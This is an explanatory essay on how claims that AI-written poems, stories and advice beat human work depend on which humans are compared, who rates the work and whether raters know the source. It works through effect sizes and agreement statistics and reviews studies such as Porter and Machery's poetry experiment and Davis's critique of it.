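# How claims that AI output beats human work depend on which humans are compared and whether raters know the source

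## What it means to say that AI output beats human work

Researchers have asked readers to judge poems, stories, advice and professional documents written by people and by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these studies report that readers rated the AI's work higher, and headlines often shorten the result to "AI beats humans" or call the system "superhuman". AI developers also rely on judgements of this kind. Preference evaluations rank AI models by which outputs people say they prefer, and developers train new models on these judgements.

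### Why there is no answer key

Some work can be judged by a standard that does not depend on taste. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a program either returns the right number or fails to. *LitBench* (2025), which presents a test of creative-writing evaluation, contrasts creative writing with mathematics and coding, where problems have correct answers. No such answer exists for a poem. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that reasonable judges may disagree about creative work and that its "true" order of quality "is not always well-defined". The paper's own procedure collects seven times as many judgements as a single pass would, which averages out random variation but does not remove real disagreement. Collecting more ratings therefore measures people's preferences more precisely without making those preferences a property of the poem.

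Advice and reports are judged on both correctness and taste. A competent checker will find a wrong total in a report or a wrong dose in a letter of medical advice. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) criticizes earlier tests for mixing correctness with taste, and tries to separate them with WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of paired texts from which human checkers have removed differences in objective correctness. Two accurate reports can still differ in emphasis, clarity and tone. Calling one of them "better" then means that somebody preferred it or rated it higher, and a full statement of the result has to include who that was.

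### The five parts of a claim

Anyone who reports that AI work beat human work has made five choices, often without mentioning them: which AI outputs to use, which human works to compare them with, who rates them, what the raters learn about the source, and what question the raters answer.

AI outputs depend on the model, its version, the wording of the request and chance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, warns that a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. A researcher who takes the first poem a model writes is therefore testing something different from one who acts as an editor by generating fifty and keeping the best.

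On the human side, the main choice is the comparison class, meaning the group of people whose work stands for "humans", such as students, professionals or famous authors. The result also depends on which of their works the raters see and how the writers produced them. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and AI systems get the same instructions and the same access to tools. This is hard because human ability changes with the tools available, so comparing AI with a novelist who drafts with an AI assistant is different from comparing it with the same novelist using a typewriter. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call the human threshold "a moving target" for this reason, and when they define superintelligence they imagine human experts working with the technology of 2010.

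Raters may be expert raters, who have professional training in the kind of work they judge or do it for a living, or lay raters, who have no such training. They may score each item (one poem, story or report) or make pairwise comparisons, in which they see two works and pick the better one.

Which text wins can depend on the question raters are asked, a detail usually left to a methods appendix. "Which do you prefer?", "Which is better written?" and "Which would you send to a client?" can have different answers for the same pair of texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, for which eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common scoring guide, then scored each text from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance. A text can win on one of these and lose on another, so naming a single winner means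 deciding how much each should count. The benchmark includes only pairs whose scores differ by at least one point. Excluding close calls makes the test cleaner but less representative of ordinary disagreement about writing.

### Blind, open-label and reversed-label rating

A study can handle source information in three ways. In blind rating, raters aren't told who or what made the work; a pair of items might be labeled only "A" and "B". In open-label rating, they see the true source of each item. A reversed label deliberately presents AI work as human or human work as AI.

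Blind rating can mean that raters know some items came from an AI but not which ones or, in a stronger version, that they don't know AI is involved at all. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (2022) calls for the stronger version, with an expert as the judge. Raters in either version can still guess the source.

Researchers use reversed labels because open-label rating alone cannot show whether the text or the label caused a difference in scores. A human story marked "human" could score higher than an AI story marked "AI" for either reason. To isolate the effect of the label, a researcher keeps the text the same and changes only the stated source, usually for different raters chosen at random. Suppose one story averages 6 out of 10 when raters believe that a person wrote it and 5 when they believe that an AI did. The one-point difference is the label effect, which is the change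 in a rating or choice that the stated source causes when the work stays the same.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term and lists what it could mean: better than the average individual, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than humanity's collective ability. The last standard is of little use for judging poems and condolence letters, and the other three differ greatly in how hard they are to meet.

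"Above the average person" is the lowest of these standards, and even it requires defining which people are included. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and treat the median, the score that half the sample falls below, as one reference point. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021), which studies systems that sort items into categories, defines the "average" human as one drawn at random from the people who labelled the items. Most adults rarely write a poem, so a model could beat the average person at poetry and still write poems that no editor would print.

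"Above a typical professional" limits the comparison to people who do the work for a living. It is easily confused with "above a typical skilled adult", the standard used in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a widely used scheme for grading AI systems. Its "Competent" level begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. For English writing, though, "skilled" means literate and fluent in English, so a system at the 90th percentile could still write worse than the median working novelist.

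Morris and colleagues reserve the word "Superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans. Chess has a clear test for this because somebody holds the title. Writing has no champion whom everyone accepts, and Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) complained in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that language researchers often estimate their "human baseline" only vaguely. Sampling does not solve the problem either. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample is difficult to quantify, and that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

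### The measures, worked through one example

Suppose that an AI model, four amateurs and four professional writers receive the same one-line prompt. Each person writes one short story and the model writes four. A panel of lay raters scores all twelve stories from 1 to 10 without knowing their source, and each story's score is the average of the panel's ratings. All the numbers are invented.

| Source | Scores of the four stories | Mean |
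|---|---|---|
| AI model | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Amateurs | 3, 4, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Professionals | 3, 8, 8, 9 | 7 |

The AI's mean rating is 6 and the amateurs' is 5, a difference of 1 point. Whether one point is a lot depends on how widely scores vary, which the difference in means doesn't show.

Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their group's mean:

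d = (AI mean − human mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is calculated from each group's variance, which is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the group mean, divided by the number of scores minus one. The variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67 for the AI and (4 + 1 + 1 + 16) ÷ 3 = 7.33 for the amateurs. Because the groups are the same size, the pooled variance is the average of the two, 4, and its square root is 2. Dividing the difference between the means by this gives d = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, or half a standard deviation.

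Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the psychologist Jacob Cohen. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Cohen described these thresholds as arbitrary. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* advises readers to compare an effect with others in the same literature and to consider its practical consequences. A large d can come from human scores that vary little as well as from outstanding AI work. If all four amateurs had scored exactly 5, the gap would still be one point, but d would rise to about 1.7 because the human scores would no longer vary.

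Win share is the percentage of pairwise comparisons in which raters choose the AI work. Four AI stories and four amateur stories make sixteen pairs. If raters always pick the story with the higher score, the AI stories win all twelve pairs against the three weaker amateurs and lose all four against the amateur who scored 9, for a win share of 75%. If raters had no preference, the win share would be 50%.

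*Not normal*, a simulation study of skewed data, defines a closely related figure, the common language effect size, as the probability that a random observation from one group exceeds a random observation from the other. When both sets of scores follow bell curves with equal spread, it equals Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.5 that gives about 64%, well below the 75% counted above. The two figures differ because the amateurs' scores are lopsided, with three weak stories and one excellent one. A win share ignores the margin of each win, so the AI loses only the four pairs that include the excellent story, even though an editor with room for a single story would choose that one.

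Odds express the same information as a ratio, which *What are the odds you will read this article?* defines as the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A win share of 75% means odds of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, or three to one. An odds ratio compares the odds under two conditions. Suppose the raters judge the sixteen pairs again with true labels and pick the AI story in eight. The odds drop to 1, so the odds ratio of open-label to blind judging is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33. The raters chose the AI story two-thirds as often as before (eight times against twelve), not a third as often. Odds ratios usually look more dramatic than the change in percentages behind them.

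The last measure concerns the raters. Return to the blind test and take two members of the panel, each of whom judges all sixteen pairs alone and picks the AI story twelve times. Both choose the AI story in ten pairs, both choose the amateur's in two, and they split on the other four. They agree on 12 of 16 pairs, or 75%. But two people who each favour the AI three times in four would often agree by accident. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* shows how to work out how often: multiply the two raters' shares for each option and add the products. Here that is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that level:

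kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a common verbal scale, 0.33 is "fair". *TRIAGE* explains that researchers use an extension called Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters.

Kappa depends on how lopsided the choices are. If the same two raters had each picked the AI story in eight pairs and still agreed on twelve, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.5. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns, for similar reasons, that kappa values "cannot be compared reliably across studies". In medicine, a low kappa usually suggests that somebody is misreading the scans. With stories, it may only mean that the raters have different tastes, in which case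 the 75% win share is an average across those tastes.

### One set of scores, two headlines

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the contradiction among reports about AI and human ability to the choice of people in the sample. The invented scores illustrate this if the professionals replace the amateurs while the AI stories, the panel, the blind condition and the question stay the same. The mean difference becomes 6 − 7 = −1, and d becomes −0.5. The AI stories now beat only the one weak professional story, so they win four of the sixteen pairs, or 25%. Pooling all eight human writers would give both sides a mean of 6.

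A journalist who received only the amateurs' results could accurately report that readers in a blind test chose AI stories over human ones three times out of four. With only the professionals' results, the accurate figure would be one time out of four.

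## A worked case: ChatGPT's poems against famous poets

*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) compared poems by ChatGPT with poems by ten famous poets. The rest of its title adds that readers gave the AI's poems higher ratings. The press covered the result widely, and Smithsonian Magazine ran the headline "ChatGPT or Shakespeare? Readers Couldn't Tell the Difference". Porter and Machery varied both the real and the stated source of the poems, so we can estimate how much each affected the ratings.

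### The two experiments

The ten poets were Samuel Butler, Byron, Geoffrey Chaucer, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Dorothea Lasky (a contemporary American), Sylvia Plath, Shakespeare and Walt Whitman. Porter and Machery took five fairly short poems by each, none of them extremely well known. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, for a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, regardless of quality. The AI poems are therefore what a casual user would have got at the time from a one-line request.

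In the source-guessing experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a named poet and five imitations of that poet, and guessed which were which. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

In the rating experiment, another 696 people read ten poems drawn at random from the hundred, five by poets and five by ChatGPT. They scored each poem on a seven-point scale for fourteen qualities, including beauty, rhythm, originality and overall quality. Porter and Machery told one group that human poets had written the poems, told another that an AI had generated them, and told a third nothing. Since every group read the same mixture, half the labels given to the first two groups were wrong.

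ChatGPT's poems scored 1.045 points higher than the poets' on overall quality (d = 0.67). Poems scored 0.814 points lower when raters were told that an AI, rather than a person, had written them (d = 0.51). ChatGPT's poems also scored higher on every other quality except originality. According to Nature Asia, which carried the journal's press release, the group told nothing about the source also rated the AI poems more favourably, so the lead doesn't depend on false labels.

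### What correct labels would leave

An honest anthology would credit ChatGPT's poems to ChatGPT and the poets' poems to the poets. No group in the experiment read the poems that way, but the two effects allow an estimate. Take the score of a poet's poem with a "human" label as zero, and suppose that the effects simply add:

| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poet's poem | 0 | −0.814 |
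| ChatGPT's poem | 1.045 | 0.231 |

With correct labels, ChatGPT's lead shrinks to about 0.23 points, less than a quarter of its original size. The reported differences and d values imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the remaining lead is roughly 0.15 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen rating of an AI poem would exceed a randomly chosen rating of a human poem about 54% of the time, compared with 68% with the original lead.

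The table assumes that the "AI" label lowers every poem's ratings by the same amount. The label might instead lower the ratings of ChatGPT's poems more, perhaps because it draws readers' attention to clichés. Statisticians would call this an interaction, because the label's effect would depend on who wrote the poem. Nature Asia reports that the group told the poems were by AI gave lower scores on thirteen characteristics, whether or not AI had written them. The label therefore lowered scores for both kinds of poem, though perhaps not equally.

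The estimate would stay the same even if the "AI" label lowered ratings of the two sets of poems by different amounts. Suppose it lowered ratings of ChatGPT's poems by 1.2 points and the poets' by 0.428, which still averages 0.814. To keep ChatGPT's average lead at 1.045, its lead among readers told "human" would have to be 1.431, and subtracting 1.2 from that leaves 0.231 again. The two changes always cancel if both averages give equal weight to the same two labelled groups. However, the lead under correct labels would be smaller than 0.23 if the 1.045 includes ratings from readers who were told nothing, and those readers favoured ChatGPT more strongly than the labelled groups did.

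Each reader also saw only one label, which applied to all ten poems. Readers who see both labels side by side may react differently, so the estimate is a rough guide to how a mixed anthology would fare. A publisher planning to sell a book openly credited to an AI would care about the smaller lead. The group told nothing about authorship provides better evidence of which poems readers preferred based on the text alone.

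### Indistinguishable to whom?

"Indistinguishable" does not quite fit an accuracy of 46.6%. Readers who saw no difference between the two sets would have scored about 50%, and with this many judgements chance alone would rarely move the result by more than about a percentage point. These readers scored 3.4 points lower because they noticed a difference but misread it, calling ChatGPT's poems human more often than they did the poets' poems.

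Porter and Machery plausibly suggest that non-experts preferred the AI poems because simple poems are easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine-made incoherence. When participants explained their guesses, they used variants of "doesn't make sense" more often for the human poems than for the AI poems.

Most of these readers had little practice with poetry. In the source-guessing group, 90.4% read it a few times a year or less, and 66.8% were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. People who reported more experience did no measurably better. About 157 people (9.6%) read poetry more often than a few times a year, enough to suggest that frequent reading alone doesn't improve performance much. But regular readers still have much less expertise than editors or critics.

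The title also generalises from very few poems. The rating experiment used only five human ones, and recruiting 696 raters made their scores more precise but did not make the poems more representative of "human-written poetry". A more accurate title would say that people who seldom read poetry gave higher scores to five unselected imitations by ChatGPT 3.5 than to five lesser-known poems by famous poets. That result is still surprising, but it provides little evidence of how ChatGPT would do against easier human poems, because the human poems in this set were also the difficult ones.

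### Davis's critique

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT's fifty poems, with one arguable exception about a greedy merchant who repents. One of the fifty consisted of lines from the prologue to Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, and another opened with a complete stanza by Dickinson.

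Davis's observations about form are easier to check than a claim that the poems are banal. Of the 49 poems other than the Chaucer quotation, 47 alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 consist of four-line stanzas. Nearly all rhyme in pairs (AABB) or on alternate lines (ABAB). ChatGPT used these patterns even when imitating Whitman and Ginsberg, who are best known for free verse.

Davis used this to derive a rule that needs no literary judgement. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if the poem is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right for about 88% of ChatGPT's poems and 88% of the poets'. The only human poems it gets wrong are Shakespeare's five real sonnets and one poem by Ginsberg. Davis also tried it on an anthology of 702 poems in English, where it was right 85% of the time. The anthology dates from 1987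 and has no ChatGPT poems, so this test measures only how often the rule misattributes human poems to ChatGPT. Davis wrote the rule after studying ChatGPT's fifty poems and did not report testing it on new ChatGPT poems.

Even so, the rule shows that these texts are not "indistinguishable". The finding about readers still stands, because they had no such rule and no labelled samples to learn one from. Davis expects that readers would have scored much higher if they had first seen five examples of each kind, but did not test this.

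Davis's notes on the poems also show how much the results could depend on which poems are drawn. Four of the five Chaucer poems appeared in the original Middle English, and a random draw of five from the fifty human poems has about a one in three chance of including at least one of those four. If a modern reader gave such a poem a low rating because they could not follow the language, the rating would not be evidence about ChatGPT.

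Davis thinks Porter and Machery are "clearly right" about why readers preferred the AI poems, and adds that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. Davis also credits them with mostly restrained interpretations of their results. They still disagree about what "better" means, and ratings of what readers like cannot settle that. Davis considers Whitman's real poem incomparably better than the imitation and, "going out on a bit of a limb", calls this close to an objective truth.

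Comparing ChatGPT's poems with those of other poets could test the shared explanation that difficult poems put readers off. Davis suggests Longfellow, Tennyson, A. E. Housman, Kipling, Robert Frost, Edna St. Vincent Millay, Dorothy Parker and Brian Bilston, whom readers might have liked more. If the same kind of readers preferred these poets to ChatGPT 3.5, the difficulty of Eliot's and Plath's poems would account for much of ChatGPT's lead over them.

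### Unnamed poems in 1929

Readers disagreed with critics about unsigned poems long before language models existed. The critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the authors' names to criticize in writing, and published the results in *Practical Criticism* (1929). Davis quotes George Orwell's 1944 description of the results. Students praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that Orwell considered "spurious bombast", and one compared it to Keats. A sentimental ballad by "Woodbine Willie", the pen name of an army chaplain, also did well. Students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, though his reputation was then at its height, and one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

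If someone had passed off Noyes's poem as a machine's, the same comments would have supported a report that the machine had beaten Donne. Readers who don't know who wrote either poem can prefer a minor one to a famous one, so ChatGPT's win over famous poets is weaker evidence of unusual ability than it sounds. But Orwell picked out the most startling comments. Richards also collected criticism rather than scores, so the experiment provides no effect size to compare with the 1.045 points.

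A more recent study, *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, 2025), measured how closely ordinary readers' judgements match those of editors. It ranked 90 poems by where they had been published and compared that ranking with people's ratings. The best non-expert ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the ranking, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, reached 0.87. Place of publication reflects editors' taste, so the low human figure may mean that lay readers want something different from poetry rather than that they judge it badly.

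### Later studies with newer models and expert readers

Several research groups have since tested newer models, often in languages other than English. The closest parallel is a study of Czech poetry, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cut published poems at a natural break, had GPT-4.5 write another stanza, and used its first attempts unedited. From each pair, 126 readers judged either the AI's stanza or the poet's own. They identified the source correctly 45.8% of the time and liked the AI stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.4 for the poets' stanzas.

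The Czech results also support Porter and Machery's explanation. For contemporary poems, readers rated the AI stanzas 2.49 for making sense and the poets' stanzas 1.61, and they guessed the source correctly 40.2% of the time. For nonsense verse, which readers don't expect to be clear, the two kinds of stanza scored almost the same (1.80 and 1.71), and accuracy rose to 51.4%.

Czech readers' liking ratings averaged 2.3 for stanzas they believed were human-written and 1.0 for those they believed were AI-written. This gap is more than twice the one between stanzas actually written by humans and by AI. Unlike the label effect Porter and Machery measured, it is based on readers' own guesses about the source, so Marklová and colleagues could not tell whether suspecting AI lowered the ratings or disliking a stanza made readers suspect AI.

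AI and human haiku received largely similar ratings in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues, 2026), in which 144 students at Japanese universities judged Japanese haiku by six models alongside prize-winning human ones. The students identified the source correctly 49.3% of the time when the AI haiku came from GPT-5 and 50.3% when they came from Gemini 2.5. The study used only AI poems with the required 5-7-5 pattern and a seasonal word. A form this short and strict leaves less room for one side to be much longer, more regular or more obscure than the other, which may be why the AI lead disappeared. Haiku from weaker models were not consistently easier to identify. Accuracy was 67.0% for an adapted version of the older LLaMA-2, but only 52.4% for StableLM-7B, another small open model.

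In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) put far more work into the AI's poems. They coached GPT-4 in Hebrew poetry for seven months, as a teacher would in a workshop, and then selected test poems from a batch of thirty. Fifty humanities students and graduates labelled 54% of the poems by established poets as human, and 52% of the AI's. With only 150 judgements on each side, the true difference could plausibly range from 14 percentage points in the AI's favour to 18 in the poets'. The participants guessed the source without rating quality, so the test is not evidence that the poems were equally good. It also covers only what a model can produce with months of expert help, not the first five answers to a one-line request.

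In a Korean experiment, the same model came close to human poets or lost badly to them, depending on its instructions. Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, asked five literature majors to rank the poems in 40 sets of three by how natural and human-like they seemed, without telling them the source. Each set had a human poem and two by GPT-5.2, one from a basic request and one from a request with added guidance on length, line rhythm and line endings. In head-to-head comparisons derived from the rankings, the human poems won 61% of the time, the guided AI poems 56% and the basic ones 33%.

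*Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) reports a much smaller test with expert readers. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, had spent three and a half months on a poem inspired by a line from the television series *The Leopard*. GPT-5 wrote one from the same line in well under a minute. Two expert poets, who knew that one of the poems was an AI's but not which, both identified it correctly and preferred Holyoak's. The younger poet found the AI version "pretty unoriginal and bland". It consists of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB with a couplet at the end, almost exactly the pattern Davis found in ChatGPT 3.5. Holyoak points out that the two experts valued complexity, whereas Porter and Machery's readers had favoured simplicity. The test cannot show how often experts would reverse a lay verdict, because it used only one pair of poems and two readers, and Holyoak chose them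 all.

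## Which humans, and which of their works, the AI is compared with

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of human comparison group can change a result. In this example, the quality of a short story is the average score a very large panel of raters would give it, on a scale where stories by the general public have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Stories by an AI model have a mean of 1, and stories by professional writers have a mean of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality follows a bell curve in all three groups.

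### One AI and three kinds of opponent

The AI beats a random member of the public when its story's quality minus theirs is above zero. This difference also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 1 − 0 = 1 and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.118, because the variances of independent quantities add. Zero lies 1 ÷ 1.118 = 0.894 standard deviations below the mean, so the AI's win share is Φ(0.894), or 81%.

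Against a random professional, the mean difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707. The win share is Φ(−0.5 ÷ 0.707), or 24%.

Now let the opponent be the best of twenty stories by random members of the public, which is roughly what a magazine prints if it accepts one submission in twenty. An AI story of quality *a* beats any one of the twenty with probability Φ(*a*), and beats all of them with probability Φ(*a*)²⁰. For an average AI story (*a* = 1) that is 0.841²⁰, or 3%. For an unusually good one (*a* = 2) it is 0.977²⁰, or 63%. Averaging over the full range of AI stories gives the win share:

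∫ Φ(*a*)²⁰ *f*(*a*) d*a* = 0.11

Here *f* is the AI's bell curve. Multiplying 81% by itself twenty times would put the chance of beating all twenty opponents below 2%. That is too low, because the same AI story is compared with every opponent, and a good story is more likely to beat each of them.

| Human opponent | AI win share |
|---|---|
| Random member of the public | 81% |
| Random professional | 24% |
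| Best of twenty members of the public | 11% |

The best of twenty amateurs has an average quality of about 1.87 here, and so is harder to beat than a professional. To describe a comparison class, we therefore need to know how the individuals and their work were chosen, as well as whether they are amateurs or professionals.

### Students with fifty minutes

University students are the easiest writers for academics to recruit. For *I, ChatGPT* (2025), Appel, Malecki and colleagues asked 100 students at a German university to write a story "as entertaining as possible" on a set topic, such as a creative saleswoman. The students worked in a laboratory without internet access, had fifty minutes to write up to 400 words, and received course credit. In September 2023, the researchers gave the same 100 topics to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-3.5. Each of 380 readers then read one of the 200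 stories, and the researchers did not mention AI to them until the end of the survey.

Readers felt more absorbed in the students' stories, which scored 4.90 on a seven-point scale against 4.65 for ChatGPT's (d = 0.21). If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a student's story would be higher than a random rating of an AI story about 56% of the time. The 95% interval for d runs from 0.01 to 0.41, so the true difference could be close to zero. Ratings of enjoyment, novelty and appreciation (whether the story moved readers or made them think) did not differ significantly.

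These were ordinary students on a degree that combines psychology, communication and computer science, and they took part for course credit, which gave them little reason to write the best story they could. ChatGPT 3.5 still did not beat them. A headline writer could fairly have said that AI fails to outwrite undergraduates. A year earlier, Porter and Machery's paper had led to headlines comparing the same generation of ChatGPT with Shakespeare. The two results don't conflict, because the readers, the form and the human writers were all different.

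The researchers replaced ten students whose texts broke the instructions, nine for lacking a title and one for being far too long, which could have affected the result. ChatGPT needed no replacements. In a test of how reliably each follows a brief, those ten texts would have counted as failures. The students also wrote more, averaging 406 words against ChatGPT's 318, but length did not explain the difference in absorption. Appel and colleagues attribute 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap to personal pronouns in general. First-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' text and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. Adding a line to the prompt asking for a first-person narrator might have removed most of ChatGPT's disadvantage.

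Appel and colleagues expected the students' stories to vary more than ChatGPT's in their effect on readers, but found no significant difference in spread. They suggest this was because their students were too alike. Each story had about two readers, so differences in readers' tastes may also have hidden differences between the stories.

The result can depend on which students wrote the human work. Appel and colleagues cite Raffloer and Green (2025), who found that readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction stories more than those by graduate students.

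### Experts outside their usual medium

A comparison with trained experts is more demanding than one with students only if the experts' training fits the task. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) tested GPT-4 against volunteers who answer calls on a crisis line in Toronto. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of painful ones. Five responders typed a sympathetic reply to each account, and GPT-4 produced five replies to each. Raters, members of the public recruited online, saw one human and one AI reply to the same account and chose the one that addressed it better.

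An earlier experiment in the series used lay writers instead. Ten people wrote replies to all ten accounts, and seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the writers by how compassionate their replies were. The researchers kept the five writers who most often ranked highest. They used every GPT-4 reply, so the selection favoured the humans.

Some raters judged blind and others saw the true source of each reply. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose GPT-4's reply.

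| Human writers | Blind | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected lay people | 68% | 57% |
| Five crisis-line responders | 74% | 62% |

GPT-4 won in all four conditions, and showing the source reduced its win share by 11 or 12 points. Its win share was six points higher against the trained responders than against the lay people, but the two rows come from separate experiments with different raters, so this is weak evidence that the responders did worse. When the researchers compared the two human groups directly, raters found the lay people's replies no less compassionate than the responders' and preferred neither.

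The "expert humans" in the paper's title were therefore no harder to beat than five good writers from an online panel. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest this is because time pressure, severe cases and competing demands wear professionals down. The medium seems at least as likely an explanation. Crisis responders train to talk on the telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice, ask questions and adjust, but in the experiment they typed a single reply to an invented stranger. The study doesn't separate the two explanations, and five volunteers who answered an internal email are weak evidence about crisis responders in general.

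The size of the lead also depended on the kind of account. Raters scored each reply for compassion on a five-point scale, and GPT-4 led the lay writers by 0.67 points on the painful accounts but only 0.24 on the happy ones.

An earlier and much-cited test by Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with doctors, using questions from a public Reddit forum where verified physicians give advice. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, healthcare professionals rated ChatGPT's answers as higher in quality and more empathetic than the physicians'. ChatGPT's answers were also significantly longer. The physicians were answering as they usually did on the forum, where each decided how much time to give a stranger's question. The result is therefore good evidence about the answers people were getting on the forum in ChatGPT's early days, but much weaker evidence about what the same doctors would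 write for their own patients or for a researcher who paid them for a full answer.

In a later study of supportive messages that Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, the recipients rated the replies themselves. AI replies generally made them feel more heard than replies by lay people, but the two did equally well when they were accurately labeled.

### Scraped summaries and paid freelancers

Paying people to do the task properly can remove an AI lead. Researchers had long used "reference" summaries scraped from news websites as the human standard for news summarisation. These are often the highlights or opening line that an editor wrote to accompany an article rather than replace it. Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that raters preferred language models' summaries to these references. But when Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise articles, the models' summaries only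 matched the writers'.

The models in that test are now several years old, so the result can't be used to predict how a current system would do against freelancers. It does show that a large collection of human text can be a poor sample of human ability. Scraped text is cheap to collect and written by real people, but they were doing a different job from the one being tested. The same is true of the doctors' forum posts and, to a lesser extent, the crisis responders.

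Pay and time can also tilt a result in the human's favor. Holyoak spent three and a half months on one poem, far more than most working writers could give to a piece of that length, and a win for that poem doesn't mean that a poet with an afternoon would win. In a fair comparison, the human's working conditions match the claim being tested, though the two sides don't need equal time, since a model finishes in seconds. Someone testing whether AI can replace a greeting-card writer should give the writer the time and fee usual for that job.

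### Average and top scorers on creativity tests

Creativity tests are short enough for very large numbers of people to take, so researchers can compare a model with the whole range of human scores instead of one group's average. A popular one is the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A computer scores the list. It represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers derived from the company the word keeps in a huge body of text, and measures how similar each of the 45 pairs of vectors is. The score is:

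score = 100 − 100 × (average similarity of the 45 pairs)

No human rates the lists of unrelated words, which removes one source of disagreement. Writing such lists is also not a profession, so there is no professional standard to compare with the public's.

*The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people on this task and two others, and concluded that AI was "robustly more creative" on each. The top tenth of that sample is about fifteen people, too few to describe the best human scores with much confidence.

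*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared word lists from 100,000 people with the output of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models, including GPT-4, scored above the human average. None scored above the average of the top half of people, and the top quarter and top tenth scored higher still.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean, which is higher than about 79% of individual scores. GPT-4's average at its most random setting was higher than 72% of the human scores. It is fair to say both that GPT-4 beat most people and that the more creative half of people, on average, beat GPT-4.

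The comparison also favours the people at the top. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the top groups using the same scores that they then compared with the models' scores. People who happened to score above their usual level were more likely to land in the top half, and their luck raised the group's average. Each model's score was an average over 500 attempts, in which good and bad luck largely cancel. It would be fairer to pick the top half on one attempt and score them on another, or to compare the top half of people with the top half of the model's lists. The best people might well still have led, but by less.

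Even the comparison with average people depends on which people are sampled. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) reported that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of humans on the same task, compared with the 72% above. Their model settings also differed, so the difference can't be attributed to the sample alone. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions, whose mean score was 80.86 with a standard deviation of 6.58. GPT-4's average score of 85.6, which beat 72% of people in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' sample, would beat about 76% of the people in this benchmark if their scores follow a bell curve.

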